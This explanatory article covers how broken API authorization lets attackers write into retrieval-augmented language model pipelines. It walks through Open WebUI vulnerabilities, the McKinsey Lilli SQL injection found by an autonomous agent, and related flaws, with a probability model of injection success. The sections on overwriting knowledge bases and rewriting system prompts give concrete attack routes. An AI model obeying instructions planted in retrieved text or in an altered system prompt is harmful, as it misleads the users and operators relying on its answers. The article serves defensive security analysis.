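# How API flaws and broken authorization let attackers inject prompts into retrieval-augmented language models

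## How an API flaw reaches a model's context

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, one small piece (a token) at a time. It learns only during training, so a company that wants answers about last week's prices or its own refund policy has to supply that material with each question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to do this. The application searches a set of documents, its knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) say RAG improves factual grounding. Operators can also update the information an assistant uses by refreshing an index instead of retraining the model.

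Many of these applications reach their documents through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, such as a request to fetch article 41 or replace its text. Like other software, APIs have bugs. If a bug lets an outsider replace the text of article 41, an application that retrieves the article will put the outsider's text in the model's input where the company's text should be.

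### From document to answer

Palanisamy and colleagues split a typical pipeline into indexing, which happens ahead of time, and inference, which happens whenever someone asks a question. Steps 1 to 4 here are indexing, and the rest are inference.

1. **Ingestion.** A program collects the documents: help articles, wiki pages, support tickets, uploaded files. It usually fetches them through the API of whatever system holds them, or users send them in through the application's own upload API.
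2. **Chunking.** The program cuts each document into chunks, passages that it will store and retrieve as single units. Applications often have an API request that reprocesses a document after an edit, so a change to the source can reach the chunks without anyone reviewing it.
3. **Embedding.** A second model, frequently a hosted service with its own API, turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
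4. **Storage.** A vector store keeps the numbers together with the text of the chunks, usually in named collections. Its API accepts requests to add, overwrite and delete them.
5. **Retrieval.** The application embeds the user's question in the same way and asks the vector store for the k chunks whose numbers are most similar to it, where k is a small number that the developer sets.
6. **Assembly.** The application joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the question and the k chunks into one text, the context. Some applications load the system prompt itself from a database behind an API. Space is finite, and Palanisamy and colleagues point out that one passage can displace another at this step.
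7. **Answer or tool call.** The model produces text. Part of that text may be a request to a tool, which the application sends to yet another API in order to look up an order or issue a refund. The tool's reply goes back into the context.

An attacker can insert text into this pipeline through any write path, meaning any route by which text gets into a source that the model later reads. Write paths include the source documents, the vector store, a stored system prompt and a tool's reply. The path affects how easily people can notice the change. Any employee who opens the help article can notice a false sentence in it, but if the attacker writes the sentence straight into the vector store, the article stays unchanged and only the model's copy is wrong.

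### Authentication, authorization and the missing check

An API should make two separate checks on a request. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. A program can get the first right and still fail at the second. In the most common authorization failure, the API checks that a caller may use a function, such as fetching records, but not that the caller may use it on the particular record requested. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks) calls this broken object-level authorization, or BOLA. It was earlier known as insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, notes that OWASP ranks it first among API risks. It is common partly because each endpoint, or address at which an API takes requests, checks permissions on its own, as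 SecureLayer7, another vendor, explains, so a developer can introduce the flaw by forgetting one check out of hundreds.

*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives an example of a read flaw. The owner of an online shop requests its financial information using the shop's identifier. When the owner substitutes a different shop's identifier, the API returns that competitor's figures. Sequential identifiers make the flaw easier to exploit because an attacker can count through them.

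A write flaw can occur in the same way. Suppose a support site lets registered members post and edit articles, and each edit request contains an article's identifier and its new text. The API checks that the caller is a registered member but not that the caller wrote the article. Any member can therefore change the site's refund policy by putting its identifier in an edit request.

OWASP's entry, which Netrun Security reproduces, requires a check that the user may perform the requested action on the requested object. Checking the action matters because an API can restrict reading carefully but leave overwriting unrestricted. OWASP also warns that comparing the caller's user ID with the ID in the request solves only a small subset of cases. That comparison can't account for documents that many users may read but few may edit. If the caller should never have been able to reach the function,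 OWASP classifies the flaw as broken function-level authorization instead.

A read flaw lets an attacker copy data but leaves the source, and the assistant's answers to other users, unchanged. With a write flaw, the attacker can change the text the model receives the next time someone asks a question, and that person may be a customer or an executive with no connection to the attacker. For example, the flaws in Open WebUI, a chat application, let people overwrite documents used by other users' models. A read flaw can also help an attacker exploit a write flaw by revealing the identifiers of existing articles and the wording to imitate.

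### Instructions hidden in data

When an attacker alters a document that a language model reads, the new text can direct what the model does. Researchers had already shown that users could type instructions that overrode those of an application's developer, a technique called prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker plants in content an application is likely to retrieve. This lets the attacker influence other people's sessions without having access to them. They demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that they built on GPT-4. In one setting, text on a web page that was invisible to the human visitor affected the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible,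 but not how often it would succeed.

Most of the delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues described need no software flaw. Anyone can publish a web page, post on social media or send an email, and an attacker can also trick users into pasting the prompt themselves. They also mentioned assistants that retrieve personal files or documentation, where an attacker would have to poison the input data. In describing that route, they did not explore how an outsider would get write access to such private material, but a broken API is one way.

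The attack works because a model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. In a parameterised SQL query, the database parses the command first and receives the user's value separately, so nothing in the value can become a command. A model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a poisoned wiki page, an issue title and a tool's response all reach the same token stream. Developers can mark where retrieved text begins and ends, and can train models to give the system prompt more weight, but the marks are themselves tokens, and the training does not always work. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison is accurate about the missing boundary but overstates the attack's reliability, because a processor runs the code it is given every time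 and a model follows a planted instruction only some of the time.

Planted instructions are easily confused with knowledge poisoning and with direct edits to the system prompt. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker plants false content so that the model gives false answers. For example, the attacker might change the refund article to allow returns for a year instead of thirty days. If the altered article contains no instructions, a filter that looks for them will find nothing, and a model that ignores all instructions in retrieved text will still repeat the wrong period. An attacker who edits the system prompt directly changes the operator's own instructions. The edited text doesn't have to rank among the top k chunks to reach the model, and developers train models to defer to the system prompt.

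The field often uses these terms more loosely. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider the term "poisoning" insufficient on its own because it can apply to training data, a retrieval corpus, a tool description or a memory. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* includes a scenario headed "Data Poisoning" in which a job applicant hides text in a résumé telling the screening model to recommend the applicant, which is an indirect prompt injection by the definitions used here.

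### Four stages and their probabilities

For an attack of this kind to do harm, four things have to happen in order. The attacker writes the text into a source (W). The application retrieves it for somebody's question (R). The model obeys it, which means only that the output follows the planted instruction (O). And the output has an effect outside the conversation, or on the person who relies on it (E). The probability of the whole is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded:

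P(W, R, O, E) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(O | W, R) × P(E | W, R, O)

Suppose a support assistant can issue refunds, and an outsider can use the write flaw described earlier to edit a refund article. The outsider adds an instruction for the assistant to approve every refund without checking the purchase.

| Stage | What has to happen | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The edit goes through and reaches the vector store | 0.9 |
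| Retrieved | The altered chunk is among the top k for a refund question | 0.6 |
| Obeyed | The model requests the refund without checking the purchase | 0.3 |
| Effect | The refund system pays | 0.5 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.081, or about 8% for a single refund question. The outsider cannot call the refund system directly but can induce the assistant to call it. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

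The eight per cent figure understates the danger because a single injected text can affect many customers' questions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, likewise notes that injections in a RAG corpus persist after a session ends. Once the text is in place, each refund question carries a risk of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09. Over twenty such questions, the chance of at least one improper payment is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that the write succeeds gives 76%. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. They probably are not, since a model that ignores the text once is likely to ignore it again, and the true figure would then be lower.

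We can use the same arithmetic to roughly compare remedies. If an authorization check cuts the chance of a successful write from 0.9 to 0.01, the twenty-question risk falls below 1%. Suppose instead that the write flaw stays but the refund system verifies purchases itself, which lowers the last factor from 0.5 to 0.05. The risk is then still about 15%. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the order. An authorization check on this API also doesn't block text that arrives by a route open to everyone.

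The formula changes slightly for the other kinds of tampering. For knowledge poisoning, "obeyed" becomes "repeated as true". For an edited system prompt, the retrieval factor is close to 1 because the application loads the prompt every time.

It also helps in interpreting evidence. A vulnerability report showing that an outsider can overwrite a document establishes only W. An experimenter who pastes hostile text directly into a context assumes W and R and measures O. Both might be described as successful attacks, and a published attack success rate can refer to either part of the chain or to all of it. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by an obedience rate from another is also risky, because wording that makes a passage easy to retrieve may make it less effective as an instruction.

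### The two halves in OWASP's lists

OWASP covers the two halves of the attack in separate lists. Its 2023 API list includes Broken Object Level Authorization (API1:2023), and its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection (LLM01). *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes text that humans cannot see, provided that the model parses it. LLM08, in the same list, covers the vector store and recommends permission-aware stores and accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. The two lists barely connect these flaws. LLM08 names insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as origins of poisoned data, and an outsider who writes through a broken API doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

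The 2023 API list is still the current edition, according to SecureLayer7, but OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list for language-model applications in August. Prompt injection keeps its number, as LLM01:2026. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses moves from LLM08 to LLM09:2026, and Invicti says its scope is unchanged. LLM08 is now Hidden Context Exposure, so a reference to "LLM08" is ambiguous without the year.

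For the new edition, OWASP also compared its members' votes with a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The votes carried three-quarters of the weight. Based on the incident record alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injections were rare in practice, or if the databases recorded the faulty API but not what a model later did with the text.

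## Open WebUI: overwriting documents that other users' models read

Open WebUI is a chat application that organisations install on their own servers. Users log in through a browser, choose a language model and ask it questions. They can also upload documents to a knowledge base and attach it to a chat or a model, and the application then retrieves chunks from it for each question. *CVE-2026-45398 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the software as designed to operate entirely offline, but that does little against an attacker who already has an account. In 2026, researchers reported a series of flaws that let one user alter the text that other users' models read.

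A new knowledge base is private to its creator, who can share it with other users or groups for reading or editing. TU Wien's *Sharing*, a guide for users of the university's installation, suggests read-only sharing for a curated knowledge base, so that a whole team works from the same version. According to *Groups*, part of Open WebUI's official documentation, people with read access can view and use the knowledge base. People with write access can update or delete it and manage who else may use it. This makes them nearly equivalent to its owner, and the documentation advises giving write access only to people one would trust with the resource as if it were their own. The application stores each permission in its database as a grant, which records the resource, the person or group, and the level of access.

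The flaws let people write without such a grant. Each requires an ordinary account, so the likely attackers are employees, students or someone who has taken over their login.

### The batch-processing endpoint

The flaw with the best evidence is CVE-2026-28788, a number that identifies it in public catalogues of software flaws. It concerns the code that adds several files to a knowledge base at once. When a user does this in the browser, the request goes to the knowledge-base part of the API, which checks that the caller may change the knowledge base and then calls a function, `process_files_batch`. For each file in the request, the function hashes the text that the caller supplied and uses that text to replace what is stored under the file's identifier.

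The function doesn't check whether the caller owns the file. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2742* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, its developers appear to have meant it as an internal helper, which would be safe if only the knowledge-base code could reach it. But they also gave the function its own address in the API. A request to that address skips the knowledge-base code's checks and requires only a verified account. Open WebUI's browser interface never uses the address, so people testing the software through its normal screens would have been unlikely to find the problem.

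An attacker still needs the identifier of a file to overwrite. Open WebUI uses UUIDs, long random strings that an attacker cannot find by trying numbers in sequence. But anyone who can read a knowledge base can request a list of its files, which includes each file's UUID. A team member with read-only access to the team's documents can therefore fetch the list, pick a document and send new text for it to the batch endpoint.

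The replacement is permanent, and no one is notified, including the file's owner. According to OSV, there is also no record of the unauthorized change. The update changes only the text and its hash, so the file presumably still shows its original owner, and a colleague who later found a false sentence in it would have reason to blame that person.

Version 0.8.6 fixes the flaw. The advisory proposes checking the file's record before writing and refusing the change unless the caller owns the file or is an administrator. According to GCVE's *GHSA-JJP7-G2JW-WH3J* (2026), GitHub published the advisory on 27 March 2026. The flaw's severity is 7.1 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with a high rating for damage to data integrity and none for loss of confidentiality. The rating covers harm to the files but not what a model might do after reading them.

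### What the marker test shows

The advisory also describes a test of whether the altered text reaches a model's answer. A script logs in as the attacker, overwrites a file with text containing a unique marker string, and reads the file back to confirm the change. The tester then logs in as a different user, starts a chat with the affected knowledge base attached, and asks about the document. The model's response will include the marker, according to OSV. The advisory lists version 0.8.3, in its default configuration, as the version tested.

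This is strong evidence for the first two of the four stages set out earlier, writing and retrieval. The marker was a unique string that the model could not have learned in training, so its appearance in the answer means that the attacker's text entered another user's context and affected what the model wrote. Few vulnerability reports demonstrate this. However, the advisory presents the check of the model's answer as a step for readers to repeat, with the result they should expect. It doesn't name the model or say how many times anyone tried, and a question about the document the attacker had replaced is the easiest case for retrieval.

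The test does not show that the model would follow a planted instruction. A model that repeats a string from a document when someone asks about the document is working as its developers intended. An instruction to ignore the user's question, or to send data somewhere, would have to overcome the system prompt and any resistance the model acquired in training. The advisory nonetheless lists injecting instructions that the model will follow among the flaw's effects, and mentions code interpreters and function calling as ways to extend the attack. The work of Greshake and colleagues makes those claims plausible, but this test doesn't check them.

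It comes closer to showing knowledge poisoning, since an attacker who can make a model repeat a marker can probably make it repeat a false holiday allowance. But unlike a random marker, a false allowance might contradict another document in the same knowledge base, and the model would then have to give one version or report both.

The advisory is also vague about how the new text gets from the file's record into the model's context. The code it reproduces changes the record in the application's database, but Open WebUI by default searches the vector store to answer an ordinary question about a file, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2729* (2026), the entry for a related read flaw, shows. Either the marker also reached the vector store, or the test used a setting that puts the whole file into the context. The advisory doesn't say whether chunks of the original text stay in the store. If they do, the planted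 passage has to compete with them for a place among the top k, and some answers will still be correct.

### Deleting a knowledge base and writing a new one

CVE-2026-44554 lets an attacker remove a collection's existing documents, which would otherwise compete with the attacker's page for retrieval. The flaw is in the endpoint that imports web pages. A user sends it the address of a page and the name of a collection in the vector store, and the application adds the page to that collection. The request's overwrite option is on by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2710* (2026) explains that the endpoint never checks whether the caller owns the collection or has write access to it.

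1. The server fetches the page, which the attacker can host and word as they like.
2. It deletes the entire collection with the name given in the request.
3. It embeds the fetched text and writes it to the store under the same collection name.

After that, a search of the knowledge base can return only the attacker's text, because no other chunks remain. A parallel endpoint for YouTube has the same defect and fills the collection with a video's transcript. With the batch flaw, the attacker instead replaces one document at a time, leaving the rest of the knowledge base in place.

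The poisoned text stays until someone rebuilds the knowledge base from its source files, which are intact because the deletion affects only the embeddings in the vector store. An owner who opened those files to find out why the assistant was giving strange answers would presumably see nothing wrong. The answers themselves might be conspicuous, though. If a personnel department's assistant suddenly can't answer questions about pensions, people will complain. To avoid this, the attacker would need to copy most of the original material into the replacement page and change only the sentences that matter, which requires being able to read the original.

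OSV derives this scenario from the code and does not report testing it. The CVSS score is 8.1, higher than the batch flaw's because this attack also destroys data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44554* (2026) dates the advisory to 8 May 2026 and lists 0.9.0 as the first fixed version.

Each knowledge base's collection is named after its UUID, so the attacker has to know that UUID. Another flaw, CVE-2026-44557, exposed it. Open WebUI kept a collection with the identifier, name and description of every knowledge base on the installation, and any user could search it. By trying words such as "internal" or "project", an attacker could build a list of targets with descriptions of their contents. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2707* (2026) scores this flaw at only 4.3 because on its own it reveals only names and descriptions. The same entry says it enables the overwriting flaw, which would otherwise depend on guessing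 a random identifier. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so an administrator who patched only the "high" ones could misjudge the risk of the two combined. Version 0.9.0 fixed both.

### Permissions in one database, chunks in another

The overwriting flaw was possible because Open WebUI stores permissions in its own database but document chunks in a vector store, which identifies each collection by name and doesn't record which user owns it. The application can read, write and delete every collection in the store, so each endpoint that uses the store must first check the caller's permissions. If a developer forgets this check at one endpoint, the application becomes a confused deputy before any model is involved, carrying out the request for anyone who can name the collection.

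Andrew Orr, a researcher at the security company Tenable, demonstrated the mismatch with two requests in *GHSA-4G37-7P2C-38R9* (2026). A user without permission requests somebody's private knowledge base through the knowledge API and is refused. The same user then searches the collection with the same UUID through the retrieval API, which returns the private chunks. This flaw is CVE-2026-45398.

Open WebUI did have a function for checking access to collections. It recognised two kinds by the way their names begin, those that hold a user's memories and those that hold a single file, and applied a rule to each. For any other name it returned without an error, and the caller could proceed. Since the name of a knowledge-base collection is a bare UUID with no prefix, all of them passed. The write endpoints did not call the function at all. Orr went through the retrieval API and found the gap at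 seven endpoints:

| Request | What it allowed on someone else's knowledge base | What the code checked |
|---|---|---|
| Search one collection, or several (two endpoints) | Reading | The beginning of the name |
| Add a piece of text | Adding to it | Nothing beyond a valid account |
| Import a web page, or a YouTube transcript (two endpoints) | Replacing all of it | Nothing beyond a valid account |
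| Process an uploaded file, or a batch of files (two endpoints) | Adding to it | Rights to the file, but not to the collection |

The batch endpoint in the last row is the one from CVE-2026-28788. Orr tested version 0.8.11, five releases after the fix, when the endpoint already checked the caller's rights to the file. But the request also identifies the collection where the file's chunks should go, and the fix had not added a check of the caller's rights to that collection. An attacker could legitimately upload their own file and then have the application add its chunks to another person's knowledge base. This version of the attack leaves the original documents in place, so there are no missing documents for anyone to notice.

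Orr scores the flaw at 7.5 and rates it as hard to exploit because the attacker must know a UUID, but he lists several ways UUIDs leak. They appear in the browser's address bar, and so in shared links and the logs of network proxies. When an owner shares a model with a group, the model's description includes the UUIDs of its knowledge bases, even for group members who have no access to them. Citations in shared chats also contain the UUIDs, and people who once had access to a knowledge base may have kept its identifier. Attackers did not need any of these leaks while the searchable list of all knowledge bases was still open.

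His test of the write flaw adds text to the victim's collection, then queries the collection and confirms that the text comes back. This shows that a search can retrieve the attacker's text. The test does not involve a language model, so it stops one step short of the earlier marker test.

According to the timeline in Tenable's *Open WebUI Multiple Vulnerabilities*, the company reported the flaw on 26 March 2026 and asked a week later whether anyone had received the report. The project replied on 4 May that it would review the report soon, and published the advisory on 10 May. Tenable recommends version 0.9.5 or later. The 0.9.5 release notes, copied in gitea.alexlebens.dev's *chore(deps): update ghcr.io/open-webui/open-webui docker tag to v0.9.5* (2026), mention new write checks only at the two file-processing endpoints. They omit the web-import endpoint, probably because 0.9.0 had already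 fixed it.

The mismatch also exposes data. When a user attaches a file or knowledge base to a chat message, a function in Open WebUI turns the attachment into a search of the vector store. Three of the function's five code paths for doing this did not check access. Version 0.9.0 also fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-44560, which has a score of 6.5. According to OSV, the main consequence was that users whose access to a document had been revoked could still retrieve its contents through their model.

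A later report, Miggo's *RAG ACL Bypass in Milvus Multitenancy Mode*, suggests how difficult it is to add such checks afterwards. Open WebUI creates temporary collections, for instance when someone adds text without saying where to store it, and derives their names from the content. These names match no knowledge base in the application's database, so the repaired code let unknown names through, as Orr's suggested patch would have. An attacker could exploit this on installations that use the vector store Milvus in a mode where several knowledge bases share one table. There the application inserts the collection name into a filter that selects the right rows, and an attacker can send a "name" that contains filter syntax. The access check permits it as an unknown collection, but Milvus interprets it as a condition that every row satisfies, so the search returns other people's chunks. As in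 SQL injection, a value becomes part of a command. The report covers only reading, on version 0.9.5, and Milvus is not the default store.

The mismatch does not explain every flaw. The March batch flaw changed a record in the application's own database, where the owner's name was available for comparison. The ownership check was missing because it was in the code that normally called the function.

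### Gaining rights to a file by attaching it

Open WebUI lets the owner of a knowledge base read and change the files in it. CVE-2026-45402 arose because, when someone attached a file to a knowledge base, the application checked their rights to the knowledge base but not to the file. According to Corgea's *Open WebUI*, a security company's copy of the advisory, an attacker could create an empty knowledge base and attach a victim's file to it using the file's UUID. The application then treated the file as part of a knowledge base the attacker owned, so its permission check passed and the attacker could read and edit the file through ordinary requests.

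The altered text keeps the identifier of the victim's file, so it enters a model's context when the victim or anyone else uses that file for retrieval. The advisory's demonstration replaces the file's contents with a single word but does not test a model's response.

The same advisory covers a weaker variant that uses folders and gives only read access. A user could list someone else's file in a folder of their own and start a chat there, and the model would answer from the file. Open WebUI removed such entries when it next displayed the list of folders, but the model might already have answered by then. Corgea scores the flaw 8.1. The 0.9.5 release notes don't mention the CVE number, but they describe a matching fix that checks the caller's read access to each file before attaching it.

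A month later, a similar flaw appeared in 0.9.5 itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54010* (2026) reports that users could attach any file's identifier to one of their own chat messages, share the chat and give themselves access to it. The application then treated the file as one that the chat's owner had shared with them, and let them read or delete it. Both flaws come from rules that derive a person's rights to a file from its links to other objects. Such rules are convenient because users don't have to grant access to each file separately, but their safety depends on the code that creates the links.

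### RAGFlow, Dify and LobeChat

Similar applications had authorization and key-handling flaws over the same period, which differed in how much they let an attacker write. The most serious by this measure is CVE-2025-69286 in RAGFlow, an open-source engine for building RAG applications. RAGFlow users can publish an assistant by sharing a link that contains a token. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-69286* (2025) explains that the software generated these tokens and the owner's personal API key by the same method from predictable inputs, so anyone who had one could work out the other. Anyone with the link could therefore compute the owner's key and take full control of the account, presumably including the documents from which the assistant answers.

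This attack requires no account and has a score of 9.8. It is a failure of authentication, whereas the Open WebUI flaws are failures of authorization. The API treats an attacker with the stolen key as the owner, so even an ownership check on every document would approve each request. Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw. The entry contains no reports of anyone using a derived key to alter a knowledge base.

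The four flaws in Dify that became public in June 2026 mostly expose data. Dify is a platform for building and hosting AI applications, and its cloud service keeps many customers, or tenants, on one installation. In SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps*, the security company Zafran explains that anyone who signed up could change another tenant's monitoring settings and receive every later message and reply from any publicly accessible application. Models don't read those settings, so the effect is eavesdropping. Two other flaws let attackers preview or retrieve other people's files. The fourth, CVE-2026-41948, has the highest score, 9.4, and lets an attacker send requests to internal APIs, including requests that can change data. Zafran warns that these could affect other tenants' environments, though the article gives no example in which an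 attacker altered what a model retrieves. Dify 1.14.2 fixes all four flaws.

LobeChat, another chat application, had almost the same read flaw as Open WebUI. Up to version 2.2.9, its search for relevant chunks did not restrict results to the requesting user's files, according to *CVE-2026-59098* (2026), published in July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A logged-in attacker could supply the identifier of someone else's file and receive passages from it. Two separate projects made this mistake, which suggests it is easy to make. A similarity search works without an ownership check, and a developer who tests it from a single account will see nothing wrong.

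### Later advisories and the evidence of exploitation

More Open WebUI advisories appeared after the spring. CVELogic lists a broken object-level authorization flaw, fixed in version 0.9.6, in the tool that models call to search knowledge files. In August, GitLab's *CVE-2026-70487* (2026) described another read flaw, in which users could define a temporary model within a chat request and attach any file to it as knowledge without the application checking whether they were allowed to read the file. The release notes for version 0.13.0, dated 3 November and copied in Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026), announce security fixes but do not list them. Advisories are to follow once the CVE numbers are assigned, so it is not yet known whether any of the fixes concern write access to knowledge bases.

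None of the advisories reports an attack on a working installation. In May, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-28788* (2026) showed that the batch-endpoint flaw was absent from the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and that its EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days, was below 1%. These general indicators suggest little or no exploitation, but neither is well suited to this kind of attack. A colleague who changes a sentence in a shared document from inside the company network sends one ordinary-looking request from a valid account. The flawed versions kept no record that an unauthorized user had made the change, so an organisation might have been unable to tell such an attack from a mistake by the document's owner.

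## McKinsey's Lilli: an unauthenticated API and a database that held the prompts

An attacker needs an account to exploit the Open WebUI flaws. In March 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that it had broken into an AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey from the open internet without an account. It said an attacker could have used the same route to rewrite the system prompts that control how the system answers tens of thousands of consultants. McKinsey confirmed and fixed a vulnerability, but nearly every detail of the break-in comes from CodeWall, which sells security testing.

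### Lilli and its retrieval pipeline

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, naming it after the first professional woman the firm hired, in 1945. Employees use it to chat with a model, analyse documents and search McKinsey's past research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, Lilli searches more than 100,000 internal documents and handles over 500,000 prompts a month for a firm of more than 43,000 people.

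In early 2025 Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described Lilli's retrieval process to The Stack, a technology news site. McKinsey turned its documents into embeddings with an OpenAI model. Lilli searches the documents by meaning and keyword, using metadata that another OpenAI model generated. A re-ranking model from Cohere then refines the results, and McKinsey's own filter checks their relevance. Lilli writes its answer from the best chunks and cites the documents they came from.

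### From public documentation to the database

CodeWall's product is an AI agent that looks for security flaws without a human directing each step. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model for prominent organisations with public policies on reporting flaws, and that the model chose McKinsey. On 28 February the agent started with only a domain name. CodeWall describes the attack as follows:

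1. The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the public internet. It covered more than 200 endpoints.
2. Twenty-two of those endpoints required no authentication.
3. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database. When the agent sent it a request, the database's error messages repeated the names of the request's fields word for word. This suggested that the application was copying those names into its SQL commands.
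4. The agent made fifteen attempts, learning a little more about the command from each error message, until real data came back.
5. It combined this SQL injection with a broken object-level authorization flaw to read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours, and Price said the model usage cost $20. The fifth step is a little puzzling, because an agent that could read the entire database should not have needed a second flaw to see search histories. Perhaps the histories were stored elsewhere and the injection supplied the identifiers needed to request them.

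### Why parameterised values do not protect field names

Lilli's developers had taken the standard precaution against SQL injection, but only for half of the request. The endpoint accepted JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Suppose a search request has a field called `query` with the value "retail banking" and a field called `office` with the value "Oslo". An application might save it with this command:

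`INSERT INTO searches (query, office) VALUES (?, ?)`

The question marks are placeholders for the two values, which reach the database separately and so can't become part of the command. A placeholder can't stand in for a table or column name, because the database needs those names to parse the command. If the application copies the names from the request, the sender is writing part of the command and can change what it does by replacing `office` with a fragment of SQL, even though both values are still parameterised.

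OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists table names, column names and sort order among the parts of a query that placeholders cannot protect. Ideally, the application's own code supplies these. Where it can't, OWASP advises developers to accept only names on a list of expected ones, though it considers the need for this check a symptom of poor design. In the example, the application would accept only the fields `query` and `office`.

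This kind of injection is easy to miss because most security tests put hostile text into the values. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, failed to find the flaw, and Price says that McKinsey's tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years. A tool that examines the source code may do better. Veracode sells such tools, and its guide *CWE 89 SQL Injection flaws* describes warnings triggered by variable table or column names, even in statements whose values are all parameterised.

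The damage an injected command can do depends on the rights of the application's database account. OWASP recommends giving each application its own account, with only the rights it needs. If CodeWall is right, the endpoint for saving searches used an account that could also change system prompts.

CodeWall says a single UPDATE statement in one HTTP call would have been enough to change the prompts. It does not explain how it established this, and it does not report trying such a statement, even on a harmless row. An injection into a command that adds rows to one table does not automatically let an attacker change rows in another. That often requires database software that accepts a second command in the same request.

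### The figures

CodeWall published these counts of what its agent could reach:

| Material | CodeWall's figure |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Document chunks | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model |

Nobody outside the two companies has verified them, and some are less alarming than they look. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, an unnamed source close to the firm said that McKinsey stored the actual files separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall itself describes sensitive file names and download addresses, so the 728,000 may be entries in a list rather than documents the agent opened.

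It is also unclear whether the agent retrieved all 46.5 million messages or only learned how many there were. An attacker can get a table's row count from a database without retrieving any of the rows. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, security analyst Edward Kiledjian writes that he could not tell whether CodeWall's figures, including this one, were counts of records the agent retrieved, totals inferred from metadata, or something in between.

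### What an attacker could have changed

CodeWall says McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database, where an attacker could have rewritten them through the injection. Consultants might then have received subtly altered financial models or risk assessments. The attacker could also have instructed Lilli to include confidential information in its answers, hoping someone would paste it into a client document.

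An attacker could have done all of these things. Choda (2026) notes in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026* that CodeWall does not claim to have changed a prompt. Choda, who runs a security training company, also found no report of anyone else exploiting the flaw.

Later accounts have made the claim sound more certain than it is. Wharton's commentary *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) refers to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall reported that its agent found 95 configurations, which included model settings as well as prompts, but it did not say that all 95 were writable. They may have been, if they were all in the database that the injection reached.

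There is less evidence that an attacker could have changed the document chunks. CodeWall lists them among the things its agent found after it "didn't stop at SQL", and says they were in a database that anyone could read. It does not say that anyone could write to them, or whether the same database held the chat messages. If it did, the claim of full write access would cover the chunks too, and an attacker could have altered the research Lilli uses to answer questions.

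Even with that access, an attacker would find it hard to predict the effect on answers. Rewriting a chunk's text does not by itself change its embedding, so a search by meaning would still find it for the same questions. But Cohere's re-ranker would presumably score the new text and might rank it lower. Lilli also cites its sources, so a consultant who opened the original document could notice that it didn't match the answer.

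CodeWall's report therefore covers only writing, the first of the four stages, and CodeWall claims it could write but describes no test. The report includes nothing comparable to the Open WebUI marker test, which checked whether altered text reached another user's answer. CodeWall had a good reason not to run such a test, because changing a prompt in a live system could have affected the advice consultants were preparing for clients.

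### Prompts and retrieval settings as database rows

Rewriting a system prompt differs from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants an instruction in text the model retrieves. A planted instruction usually conflicts with the operator's instructions, and a well-trained model follows the operator's. When an attacker rewrites the system prompt itself, there is no such conflict, and a better-trained model will follow the attacker's instructions more reliably. A filter that checks only retrieved text won't detect the change either.

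CodeWall points out that an attacker could also rewrite the prompt to make Lilli follow instructions it finds in documents, which would make later indirect injections more likely to work.

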